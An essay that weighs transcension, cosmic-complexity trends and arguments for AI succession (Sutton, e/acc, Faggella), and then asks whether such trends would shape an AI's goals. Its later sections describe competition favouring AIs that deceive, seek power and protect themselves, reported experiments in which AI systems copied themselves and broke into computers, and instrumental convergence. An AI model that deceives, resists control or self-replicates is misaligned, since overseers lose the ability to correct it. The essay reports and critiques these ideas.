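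Transcension and galactic expansion are rival extrapolations from the growth of computing. Kurzweil predicts that intelligence will spread out and turn the matter of the cosmos into computers, while Smart proposes that it will shrink. The trend alone cannot show which is right, because people have advanced on both Barrow's scale of miniaturisation and Kardashev's scale of energy use. Since 1950, transistors have shrunk to a few dozen nanometres and the world's energy use has grown roughly sixfold. The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković has also argued, without relying on Smart's black holes or cosmic embryo, that advanced societies would rather improve the space they have than build empires.

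The silence is only weak evidence for Smart's hypothesis, because we would see the same sky if intelligence were very rare, as it would be if life had to pass several hard steps. Suppose someone initially assigns a 49 per cent chance to civilisations being common and expanding, 50 per cent to their being rare, and 1 per cent to their being common and transcending. An empty sky rules out the first possibility, which raises the chance of transcension from 1 to about 2 per cent and the chance of rarity from 50 to about 98 per cent.

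### Predictions and searches

To his credit, Smart makes predictions. He expects each civilisation's radio and television signals to stop as it approaches transcension. Later, the planet itself should seem to vanish. Planets with signs of life should be much scarcer in the oldest inhabited part of the galaxy, an inner ring he calls the galactic transcension zone, than farther out. He allows for brief broadcasts and a little engineering by young civilisations in small parts of a few galaxies.

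The radio prediction would hold under almost any theory. The Harvard astronomer Abraham Loeb told Universe Today that Earth has become quieter because people now use optical fibre and have retired the powerful radars that watched for missiles during the Cold War. A planet could therefore become radio-quiet without its civilization turning inward.

In 2021 Smart predicted that within a few decades astronomers would see Earth-like planets "winking out". This is very unlikely even if he is right about everything else. If each such planet transcends once in 10 billion years, astronomers who watched a million of them for 30 years would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing one disappear. An Earth-mass black hole would be about 18 millimetres across but would pull on its star exactly as the planet had, so astronomers could distinguish a planet that had transcended from one that had been destroyed.

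The missing planets are a better test, because they do not require anyone to be watching at the right moment. But astronomers have not confirmed signs of life on any planet beyond Earth, so they have no frequencies to compare yet. A shortage near the centre of the galaxy could also have a simpler cause, since stars explode more often there and the radiation could kill life on nearby planets.

Neither Frank Drake's 1960 search of two nearby stars with a radio telescope nor any search since has found a confirmed signal. One group of astronomers calculated in 2018 that if the space of possible signals were Earth's oceans, radio searches had examined only about as much water as a hot tub or small swimming pool holds. Other astronomers look for waste heat, the infrared radiation that any civilisation using a large share of a star's or a galaxy's light would have to give off. A survey of about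 100,000 galaxies, published in 2015, found none that turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into such heat. A 2024 search of 5 million stars found seven that might have partial shells around them, but follow-up observations suggested that distant dusty galaxies explained at least some of these candidates.

These results count against galaxies full of civilisations that use large amounts of energy, and transcension predicts that no such galaxies exist. A civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light could have gone undetected in the 2015 survey. Loeb thinks that thermodynamics requires even withdrawn civilisations to give off some heat, but one beside a black hole could hide much of it by dumping it in. The philosopher Clément Vidal, who founded a research community with Smart in 2008, suggests looking at black holes that are pulling matter from companion stars. Centauri Dreams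 notes that a civilisation that drew its energy from a black hole might look just like one of these systems occurring naturally.

### One exception is enough

Smart claims in his subtitle that advanced civilisations "invariably" leave our universe, and his explanation for why we have detected none works only if there are no exceptions. If 10,000 civilisations have arisen in our galaxy and all but one have turned inward, the remaining one could still have filled the galaxy.

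Smart answers that holdouts are developmental failures, which become very rare late in the life of any developing system. Evo Devo Universe, the community he founded with Vidal, gives the example of human pregnancy, where the miscarriage rate falls from 40 per cent in the first week to 0.1 per cent in the forty-second. But a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is still too high to explain the silence. Among 10,000 civilisations, it would leave ten holdouts on average, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000. The number of civilisations is only an illustration, but the more common intelligence is, the harder the silence is to explain this way, and Smart thinks intelligence is common.

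The falling rate of embryo loss may not show growing stability either. A reader of Smart's 2021 essay objected that embryos with serious defects die early, so the survivors were healthy all along. If 40 per cent of embryos had a fatal defect and the rest had none, losses would drop to zero once the defective ones had died, although no embryo had become sturdier. Smart replied that mature networks also stabilise the organism. He was not sure which effect mattered more, but his intuition favoured stabilisation.

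A holdout also survives, unlike a miscarriage, so cancer is a better comparison. In cancer, a few cells escape the body's controls and keep dividing, and their initial rarity does not stop them from becoming numerous. After 20 million years of spreading, the descendants of a single holdout could outnumber all the civilisations that had followed the normal course.

Smart gives other reasons to expect that no civilisation would want to expand. He thinks a civilisation would learn more by shrinking than by travelling, because better technology developed at home would keep overtaking slow ships, and it could use a black hole as a lens to observe the galaxy without travelling. He also expects minds that can simulate the outside universe to find it boring. These are reasons for curious minds to stay at home, but they are weaker for a group that wants more memory, a refuge from its neighbours or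 more descendants. A civilisation able to build black holes could also launch a few probes with trivial effort.

Smart suggests that ethics would stop advanced civilisations from sending messages or probes. Civilisations that develop separately learn different things, so contact that made them more alike would reduce what each could contribute when they met. Advanced civilisations might therefore all forbid one-way contact. But every faction would have to obey the rule for billions of years. The radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev began sending greetings to nearby stars in 1999, and Smart, who knew him, says Zaitsev did not ask permission. Smart can reply that we are a young civilisation, but this assumes that older civilisations would be more uniform, which is the point in dispute.

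Greater efficiency does not remove the need for resources. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power found more uses. The same has happened with computing. Despite the trillionfold gain in computations per joule, data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, by the International Energy Agency's estimate, and the agency expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030. Smart writes that only intelligence and the laws of physics limit the inward acceleration, not resources, but the laws of physics also limit efficiency. If chips can become a million times more efficient and efficiency doubles every two and a half years, they will reach the limit in 50 years. Computers that avoid erasing bits could go further, but the less energy they waste, the more slowly they run.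 Once efficiency stops improving, more computing will require more energy, eventually from more stars.

### Machines and the silent sky

Recent proposals give AI a larger role in the explanation. According to Universe Today, the astronomer Michael Garrett argued in 2025 that technology may accelerate so quickly that a civilisation soon passes beyond anything we could recognise or detect. His argument shares Smart's idea that civilisations fall silent early, but does not require black holes or a universe that develops. It does require the resulting machines to be undetectable, and machines that spread and consumed starlight would be detectable.

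Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, goes further than Smart, whom he cites. He defines civilisation as a set of technologies that make up for the limits of bodies and brains, as writing does for poor memory. He argues that if AI or bioengineering eventually produces minds without those limits, they will have no use for technology and will abandon it, so the most and least advanced minds would both be invisible to us. But he starts from a mind with unlimited memory and processing, and no physical mind can have either. A mind that stores and erases information needs matter and energy, and whatever it uses to collect them is technology by his own definition.

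In *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, Tomaswick (2026) reports a suggestion that aliens have handed space exploration to superintelligent AI. This fits poorly with transcension because the machines go outward. It also leaves part of Fermi's question open, since we would still need to explain why none of the explorers is visible here. Smart's hypothesis and this proposal both assume that advanced machines come next, but they differ on what those machines would do. Even a firm belief in the carrier claim therefore does not settle whether machines would spread across the galaxy or disappear from it.

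## Arguments that machine intelligence must and should come next

Smart assumes that machine minds will arrive, but the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that they will. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. He defends both the carrier claim, that machines will come next, and the duty claim, that people should welcome them.

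### Sutton's four premises

Sutton gave his case for the carrier claim in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*. It has four premises:

1. Humanity has no government or organisation that gives it a unified point of view.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

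He concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and adds that it could turn out well or badly.

"Inevitable" is a strong word for a conclusion that needs four premises. If each were 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 66 per cent likely. Sutton can answer that he sets no deadline, and that something with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 63 per cent chance of happening within a century and a 99 per cent chance within five. But the same is true of events that would end AI research for good, such as a catastrophic war. If one of those also had a 1 per cent chance each year, it would be as likely to come first as machine intelligence.

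A halt to AI development is hard to arrange because humanity is not unified. A country that stops building AI may lose ground to one that carries on, and treaties can fail. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. But governments have also stopped things without agreeing on how to run the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, Cold War rivals agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and production has almost ceased. That was easier because industry could find substitutes, and nobody has a substitute for superintelligence. Sutton's premise is therefore a reasonable forecast, but the outcome depends on what people choose.

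The premise that researchers will work out intelligence has good support. Natural selection, which involves no understanding, produced brains, and no known law of physics limits intelligence to living tissue. Sutton thinks the work is far from finished. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2026, he described OaK, a design for an agent that sets its own problems and learns from solving them. It needs a network that can keep learning without losing what it knows, and he admitted that "we don't have it yet", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Two months later he started his own laboratory to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

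He considers language models a dead end for superintelligence because they learn from what people have written, not from the results of their own actions. But agents built on language models already complete long, skilled tasks, so he may be underrating them. That would make his premise more likely, since researchers may not need a new architecture.

Few people dispute that machines can go beyond the human level. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and computers have neither limit. Even David Shapiro, a critic of succession, writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) that people always want a better machine than the one they have, so they will keep improving AI until it surpasses them in nearly every way.

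The weakest premise is that the most intelligent gain power. Humans dominate the other apes largely because of their intelligence. But among humans, power depends on wealth, armies, votes and inheritance at least as much as on intelligence, and the cleverest people rarely rule. Sutton can reply that people differ much less in intelligence from one another than from a superintelligence. But humans design AIs, choose their training and own the buildings that house them, while chimpanzees never had such control over humans. Intelligence also brings power only to an agent that seeks it, and what AIs would seek is a separate question.

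Machines could gain power without trying if people handed it to them. Shapiro describes how this might happen through small delegations over generations, though he doubts that it will. Some people who build AI expect something similar. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Ruxandra Teslo recalls an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity and told her, "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go." She warns that working on a technology does not make someone good at predicting its effects. Still, gradual delegation is the most plausible route to Sutton's conclusion, because it does not require the machines to be ambitious.

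Sutton's conclusion is also broader than the carrier claim because it covers AI-enhanced people. If they kept power, the next carrier of complexity would be a kind of human. His four premises are about intelligence and power, so to conclude that complexity will keep rising, one must also assume that the most intelligent successors will be the most complex.

### From replication to design

Sutton also divides the history of the universe into four great stages, with AI in the latest. Dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He calls plants, animals and people replicators because they can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child without knowing anything about brains. Designers who understand intelligence could change it in new ways and much faster.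 AIs could then design other AIs, and eventually replication might no longer be needed. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says that people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

Today's AI does not fit this scheme well. Engineers write the procedure by which a model learns, but the learning sets billions of numbers that nobody chose. Companies can copy the finished model perfectly but cannot fully explain how it works, which by Sutton's definition puts it nearer to the replicators than to the designed beings. The agent he plans might be similar. He thinks its core could be "five pages of code", which its designers would understand, but it would learn everything else from experience, so the designers could understand the code without understanding the resulting mind. He could answer that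 five pages of code are still far easier to change than a genome. That is true, but the difference is more in how quickly the makers can change what they have made than in how well they understand it.

A new stage also need not replace the old one. Stars kept shining after planets formed, and bacteria are still widespread. So even if designed minds are the next stage in Sutton's sense, they won't necessarily replace people.

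### Chaisson on machines

Chaisson, whose curve of energy rate density ends with human society and its machines, sounds even more certain than Sutton in places. He writes that new forms of complexity seem "destined to supplant humanity as the most complex system known". This is less alarming than it sounds, because humanity would only stop ranking highest on his measure, and it already has. He gives the Wright brothers' 1903 engine an energy rate density (Φm) of about 10⁶ erg/s/g, twice his figure for the whole of society a century later, yet humanity lost no power to the engine.

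If the 20-watt AI that Sutton hopes to build as a successor to humans were as heavy as the 2.2-kilogram laptop in Chaisson's data, its Φm would be about 9 × 10⁴. That would put it well below the human brain, at 1.5 × 10⁵, on Chaisson's curve.

Chaisson asks whether people should halt the growth of machines to preserve their humanity. He answers that, given the natural rise of his curves, "we should not and could not". This fits badly with the rest of his paper, where he says that cosmic evolution has no purpose, that "evolution is not a predictive science", and that his data are not reliable enough to show whether machines will dominate people, merge with them or coexist. If the curve has no purpose and cannot predict what machines will do, it cannot show that people should not or could not stop them.

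His better reason is that growing cultural complexity has improved health, education and welfare. But this reason depends on human interests, so it would count against machines once they began to damage those interests.

### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a largely online movement that wants to speed up the development of technology, especially AI. Its founding document, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), claims support from physics. (Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon.) The argument is roughly that matter under an outside source of energy rearranges itself to capture more of that energy, so the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. In this view, life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective ways of doing this,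 and people should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up, without any special loyalty to biological life.

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who was at MIT when he proposed what he calls dissipative adaptation. He studies matter that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force also does work on it, as lightning might do to a puddle of chemicals. He starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

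P(change) ÷ P(exact reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the change releases, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a rearrangement of molecules releases heat equal to 10 kT, its exact reverse is about 22,000 times less likely. So when an outside force pushes matter through a change that releases a lot of heat, the matter tends not to change back.

Suppose a molecule has two shapes, A and B, with equal energy and a barrier between them. In the dark, half the molecules will be in each shape. A light that only A absorbs will lift molecules in A over the barrier, and they will fall into B, release heat and mostly stay there. If the light makes a molecule in A a thousand times as likely to jump to B as a molecule in B is to jump back, there will eventually be about a thousand molecules in B for every one in A. The mixture has adapted to the light, although nothing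 has reproduced.

This result suggests how matter could become organised before natural selection began. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) reports that theory and experiments have both found examples in many kinds of system. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls the idea still somewhat controversial.

Other things being equal, England's theory favours a history of absorbing energy and releasing it as heat. The result does not mean that matter evolves to consume ever more energy. The molecules in shape B have that history, but they no longer absorb the light at all. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) covers both outcomes.

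The amount of work that matter turns into heat is also only one influence on the state it ends up in, and the others are rarely equal. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), the paper on which e/acc relies, England and his colleagues compare the chances that driven matter will end up in one state or another. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that accepts England's mathematics, explains that these chances depend on four quantities: how close each state is to ordinary equilibrium, how easily the matter can get there and back, how much work it turns into heat, and how much that amount varies from path to path.

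Heat release, closeness to equilibrium and ease of assembly can favour different states. Suppose that, on the theory's logarithmic scale, heat release favours a living state over a lifeless one by 5, while closeness to equilibrium favours the lifeless state by 3 and ease of assembly favours it by 4. Overall, the lifeless state is favoured by 2, which makes it about seven times as likely. Finding the real numbers for a planet would require working out its chemistry in detail, and a scientist who had done that would hardly need the formula.

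The essay also tests the idea on a tree. Sunlight that hits a tree ends up as heat, but so does sunlight that hits bare soil, so releasing heat gives the tree no advantage. The same holds for planets. Mercury receives about the same total sunlight as Earth and, like the Moon, turns it into heat without any life. (If the universe really favoured whatever absorbs most energy, it would prefer a car park to a forest, because fresh asphalt is darker than leaves.)

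The theory also does not apply to the universe as a whole, because it requires an outside source of work and, as far as anyone knows, the universe has nothing outside it. England's work therefore supports neither the inevitability claim nor the carrier claim. It describes one of several influences on what driven matter does, and it does not mention intelligence.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also appeals to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when a population varies more in fitness, and concludes that competition works better than central control. This is a sensible argument for letting people experiment, but an awkward one for machines succeeding humans. If variety keeps a civilisation adaptable, replacing thousands of human cultures with a few kinds of machine could be a serious loss.

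### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research company, argues from moral value instead of physics. His podcast, *The Trajectory* (Faggella), is about what should come after humanity and how people might create a "worthy successor". He defines this as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value", according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. Shapiro reads Faggella as saying that people are morally bound to create beings better than themselves and then make way for them.

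Faggella's position is more demanding than e/acc's because he asks for a *worthy* successor. He accepts that some successors would be unworthy, so he can't simply trust the process to produce a good one.

Faggella's argument depends mostly on the word "subsequently", which makes moral value follow from capability, intelligence and the ability to survive. But bacteria survive better than humans, and nobody thinks this gives them greater moral value. Being able to solve harder problems doesn't give one person a stronger claim to life than another either. Most people do think a human matters more than a mouse, and humans are more capable, but the more likely reason is that humans have richer experiences, relationships and plans. A machine could surpass people on every ability Faggella lists and have none of these.

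Greater moral value would not automatically give a being the right to take over. Shapiro calls the step from "superior" to "therefore must take over the cosmos" a "non sequitur from hell". People who believe they matter more than elephants can still think it wrong to wipe elephants out.

Others describe succession as humanity's purpose. In 2014 Elon Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, and in 2025 he wrote that it increasingly looked as if they were. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main software at startup and then has nothing more to do. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (Ginevra Davis, 2026) infers that, if Musk is right, humans exist in order to create superintelligence. But a bootloader has a purpose only because somebody designed it. Producing humans was not the purpose of fish, even though humans would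 not exist without their fish ancestors.

### From "is" to "ought"

Google co-founder Larry Page told Musk that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Page was making both the carrier claim, by describing the step as natural, and the duty claim, by judging it desirable.

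The Scottish philosopher David Hume described this kind of step in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. Facts do not establish a duty without a further premise about what is good or right. Philosophers have argued over possible exceptions, such as the step from "she promised" to "she ought to do it", but that example does not apply to a trend in the universe, which involves no promise.

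An advocate could reach the duty claim by adding the premise that people ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards, but this premise is hard to believe. The universe tends towards greater disorder, and probably towards heat death, yet nobody has a duty to bring heat death closer. For most of history nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and nobody now thinks that doctors were wrong to prevent such deaths. An advocate could restrict the premise to growing complexity, but whatever justifies choosing that trend over the others would then be the real reason for the duty.

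The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued in his Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893) that society makes moral progress by "combating" the "cosmic process", not by imitating it or running away from it. He used "cosmic process" to mean the workings of nature, which among living things take the form of a struggle for existence that often rewards strength and cunning. He later compared civilisation to a garden, which lasts only as long as somebody keeps out the weeds.

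Huxley thought people could not hold off the cosmic process forever. Evolution had taken the upward road for millions of years, he said, but one day it would reach a summit and start downhill. He still thought people should resist the process for as long as resistance did any good, rather than help it along because it was unstoppable in the long run.

The philosopher John Dewey objected in 1898 that Huxley had set humans apart from nature, when gardeners and their ethics are products of evolution too. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help the accelerationists. If everything people do is part of the cosmic process, then so is a law that bans superintelligence, and any policy at all would be compatible with the "will of the universe".

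### Richer minds

The best reply to Hume and Huxley is that rising complexity might be good for what it brings, rather than in itself. As far as anyone knows, only complicated nervous systems have thoughts and feelings, and a human's are probably richer than a worm's. If minds more complex than ours could have deeper understanding, friendship or joy, we would have a reason to want them to exist. This argument passes Hume's test because it starts from a judgment that such minds are good. Sutton similarly tells Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves, and that creating AI would be a great success in that effort.

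But if minds are what matter, complexity matters only where it produces them. A jet engine, or an intricate set of computers that felt nothing, would have no value of this kind. The e/acc notes dismiss the worry about unconscious superintelligence by asserting that such "zombie" systems would lose out to conscious ones, but they give no evidence, and consciousness does not appear in England's equations. A duty to create machine minds for the sake of their experiences would require good reason to think that the machines would have experiences, and philosophers and scientists have not agreed on how to tell.

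The argument is also a stronger case for adding minds than for replacing existing ones. Someone who thinks that happy children make the world better may have a reason to have children, but not a reason to kill existing people to make room for them. A strict utilitarian might disagree if machines could produce far more happiness from the same resources. This position is coherent, but few people hold it, and it would equally favour replacing today's humans with happier ones.

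If machine minds did have interests, people would have duties toward them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argues that treating powerful AIs as mere slaves would be unethical, and that in some contexts people might regard them more as citizens than as tools. If AIs can suffer, he has a strong case. But the decent treatment that citizens owe one another does not include handing over control of the country.

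The prospect of richer minds is no reason to hurry. The Sun will shine for about five billion more years, so a thousand years of caution would take one five-millionth of that time, whereas humanity could not undo its own extinction. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that people first become wiser, individually and together. If a much wiser humanity then decided to hand over to its successors, that would be very different from handing over now. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Faggella interviewed, goes further, proposing that the successor should be a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

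### Why argue for the inevitable?

Sutton calls AI the inevitable next step in the universe, but he also urges people not to stand in its way. He told an audience in Singapore that people must "resist the calls for centralised control", according to the National University of Singapore (NUS) page *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). In 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", as Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* reports. People need to be talked out of resisting only if resistance might work, and in that case succession is not inevitable. The same problem faces e/acc, which says both that thermodynamics favours its future and that people must fight the regulators who might prevent it.

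Sutton has two good replies. One is that he opposes central control for ordinary political reasons. He fears that the authorities would abuse their power, and he thinks that cooperation between many independent parties is the source of what is good in the world. These reasons would be just as strong if the universe had no direction. The other is that people can face an unavoidable change well or badly, and how they face it may affect how it turns out, just as it makes sense to write a will even though everyone dies.

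The second reply concerns what kind of succession there will be, rather than whether there will be one. Patel told Sutton that someone in Russia in the 1900s might have agreed that the country needed change, but should have asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. He suggested treating AI as parents should treat children, trying to give them good values without planning their careers. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he doubted that there are any values everyone shares, and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. But building a successor also decides the future for everyone, including the people who object.

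The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, makes the related criticism that telling people AI is coming anyway, so they should get on the bandwagon, can end a moral debate without answering any of its questions. Kulveit suspects that this is part of the claim's appeal. He argues that people who build AI while fearing what it might do feel a painful tension, and that a story in which replacing humanity is noble or unavoidable relieves it. Sutton also points to motives on the opposing side, saying in the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI are stoking it. Both men may be right about why some people hold their beliefs, but a comforting or profitable belief can still be true. Kulveit accepts this and keeps his arguments against succession separate from his account of why the idea spreads.

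One of those arguments is about consent. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so Kulveit expects that handing it to machines soon would require force or trickery. Teslo asks when most of humanity would agree to be governed by an AI. Sutton accepts the principle behind these objections. He told Patel that any such change should be voluntary. But people can refuse a voluntary change, so a succession that met his condition would not be inevitable.

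## What a cosmic trend implies about one AI's goals

Suppose machines do come to hold most of the power, with or without human consent. What happens next then depends on what those machines want. According to the goal claim, an advanced AI will want complexity for its own sake, even if nobody built it to. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Complexity rises over cosmic history.
2. Intelligence helps to raise it.
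3. An advanced AI will be highly intelligent, so it will be part of the rise.
4. Therefore that AI will aim at complexity.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth does not follow, because only the fourth is about what an agent wants. This is the fallacy of division, the assumption that a part must share the properties of the whole. For example, a traffic jam on a motorway moves backwards at roughly 15 kilometres an hour, because cars leave it at the front and join it at the rear. But every car in the jam is moving forwards or standing still, and no driver wants the jam.

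Rising entropy is a better-established trend than rising complexity. An adult who uses 131 watts in a room at 20 °C adds about 0.45 joules per kelvin to the world's entropy every second, or more than a billion joules per kelvin over eighty years. Everything anyone has ever done on purpose has raised total entropy, yet people don't generally want more disorder, so taking part in a trend doesn't by itself give an agent that trend as a goal.

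### Contraception

A defender of the goal claim might answer that entropy did not shape human desires. Natural selection did, so it is a fairer test.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains that selection gave animals stand-ins for the goal of leaving descendants, rather than the goal itself. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these stand-ins vicarious selectors. An animal that spits out bitter berries avoids many poisons without knowing what poison is. Sexual desire is another stand-in. For most of history it reliably led to children, so people did not also need to want as many descendants as possible.

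Reliable contraception separated sexual desire from reproduction. The world average fertility rate has fallen from about five births per woman in the 1960s to about 2.2 now. Couples who use contraception usually know that the biological function of sex is reproduction, but this knowledge does not make them want ten children.

Selection favoured reproduction in every generation of our ancestors for billions of years and still produced people who don't aim at it. The link between cosmic complexity and an AI's goals is much weaker than the link between selection and human goals, because companies do not reward AIs in training for adding complexity to the universe.

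### Paperclips and forests

Imagine two equally intelligent AIs. One, from a thought experiment by Bostrom, wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The other tends forests and wants them to contain as many species as possible.

Both AIs obey the second law of thermodynamics by turning useful energy into waste heat, and both run machines with a much higher Φm than the Sun's. Both try many designs and keep the ones that work, so the law that Wong and colleagues propose would apply to both. Functional information would increase for bending wire in one case and for keeping beetles alive in the other. The repeated parts of their equipment would also wear differently and grow less alike, as McShea and Brandon expect of the pickets in a fence. Someone who knew only these laws could not tell which AI wanted which result.

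An AI's goal could even require reducing complexity. Suppose it only wants to sort the Earth's crust into about ninety blocks, each a pure element. Like a refrigerator, it would create order locally, and its sorting machines would improve with each new design. It would make the planet less varied without breaking any of these laws.

The trend could still affect an AI's goals if some mechanism linked the two. Four plausible mechanisms are competition between AIs, the usefulness of resources, the AI's own reasoning about the trend, and the breakdown of its original goal.

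### Competition between AIs

Selection is still shaping human desires. If a wish for many children runs in families, the people who have it will leave more descendants, and eventually most people might have it. AIs could go through the necessary generations much faster.

Evolution by natural selection does not require DNA. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists three conditions for it, which he takes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AIs will meet all three, since companies customise them in different ways, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

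In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AIs never to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught. The second group has more options and will tend to make more money, so rivals will copy it. For similar reasons, he expects competition to favour AIs that deceive people, seek power and protect themselves. He calls such AIs selfish because of their behaviour, not their motives, since they "need not intend to maximize their fitness" to act as though they did.

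If one AI in a thousand belongs to a variant that spreads 10 per cent faster per generation than the others, that variant will make up half of the population after about 73 generations. That would take humans about 1,800 years, but it would take AIs about three days if each generation lasted an hour.

Selection favours whatever spreads, which need not be complex. Suppose two AIs do the same job equally well, but one has ten times as many parts and needs ten computers instead of one. A company with a hundred computers can run ten copies of the complicated AI or a hundred of the simple one. Selection would favour the simple one, much as it allowed the bacterium *Buchnera* to lose most of its genes inside aphids.

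Hendrycks argues that a mixed group of AIs would make better decisions and survive shocks better, just as a farmer who plants several kinds of seed is less likely to lose the whole crop to one disease. A population of AIs might therefore become more diverse. But this is a fact about the population, and each AI in it might still have a single narrow goal, such as selling advertising.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich doubt that even the selfish drives would follow. They compare AI development with domestication, in which people choose which animals breed and may choose the docile ones. The more that intelligent planners direct the process, they argue, the less it resembles natural selection. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*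 (Quillette, 2026), Boudry adds that selection can produce selfish creatures in software as well as in living tissue, but that the outcome depends on what it rewards and who controls reproduction.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, between "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. But they see the danger as nearer than Boudry does, and think that breeding can go wrong too. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they point out that breeders of complicated AIs can judge them only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. If an AI does something disastrous in one situation out of 100,000 and its makers test it in 10,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that they will see nothing wrong. The reply also cites experiments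 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in which they broke into other computers to make the copies.

The experiments show that self-copying is possible, but not that AIs have begun to evolve on their own. For the goal claim, it hardly matters whether AIs evolve in an ecosystem or are bred by people. In an ecosystem, selection would favour AIs that are good at getting copied. Breeders select for whatever they want, which is seldom complexity. Farmers bred pigs and sheep to be tame and meaty, and the animals ended up with smaller brains than their wild ancestors.

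### Complexity as a side effect

Many researchers expect clever AIs to seek resources even without competition, because resources help with nearly every goal. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed this idea, now called instrumental convergence. An AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather energy, learn more about the world and keep itself running. Quillette quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

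AIs would most plausibly make the world more complex as a side effect of pursuing other goals, so complexity could rise across the planet even if no AI cared about it. To make more paperclips, an AI would want mines, power stations, ships and laboratories to study steel. An AI protecting a forest would want satellites, fire crews and seed banks. Both would build ever more detailed models of the world.

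One can tell whether complexity is an AI's goal or a side effect by offering the AI a simpler way to do its task. If a single camera could replace the thousands of sensors in a warehouse, an AI whose only goal was to move boxes would switch to the camera. An AI whose goal was complexity would keep the sensors, and might add more even after the warehouse had closed.

Once the ore ran out, the paperclip AI's mines, ships and laboratories would be more useful to it as raw material. It would melt them down and leave a nearly uniform mass of paperclips, with perhaps a few machines to guard them. The variety of things would rise for a while and then fall, as complexity does when cream mixes into coffee. So complexity that arises as a side effect can support the carrier claim for a time, but it never makes the goal claim true.

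Heylighen thinks that the argument for instrumental convergence rests on a mistaken view of how intelligence works. No agent can work through every consequence of what it might do. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. This is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. In Heylighen's view, animals avoid it because their many separate values direct their attention to what matters. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no such guide. To remove every obstacle to production, it would have to plan for termites, rust, sunspots, burrowing rodents and endless other threats.

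But chess is a counterexample. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, has only the goal of winning. By playing against itself, it learned which moves deserve attention, and it plays better than any human while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Heylighen could answer that chess has fixed rules and the world does not. That difference is real, but AlphaZero still shows that an agent can learn what is relevant to a single goal without having many values. Nor would a paperclip AI have to remove every obstacle, just as mining companies can level mountains without planning for every sunspot.

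### An AI that takes the trend as a reason

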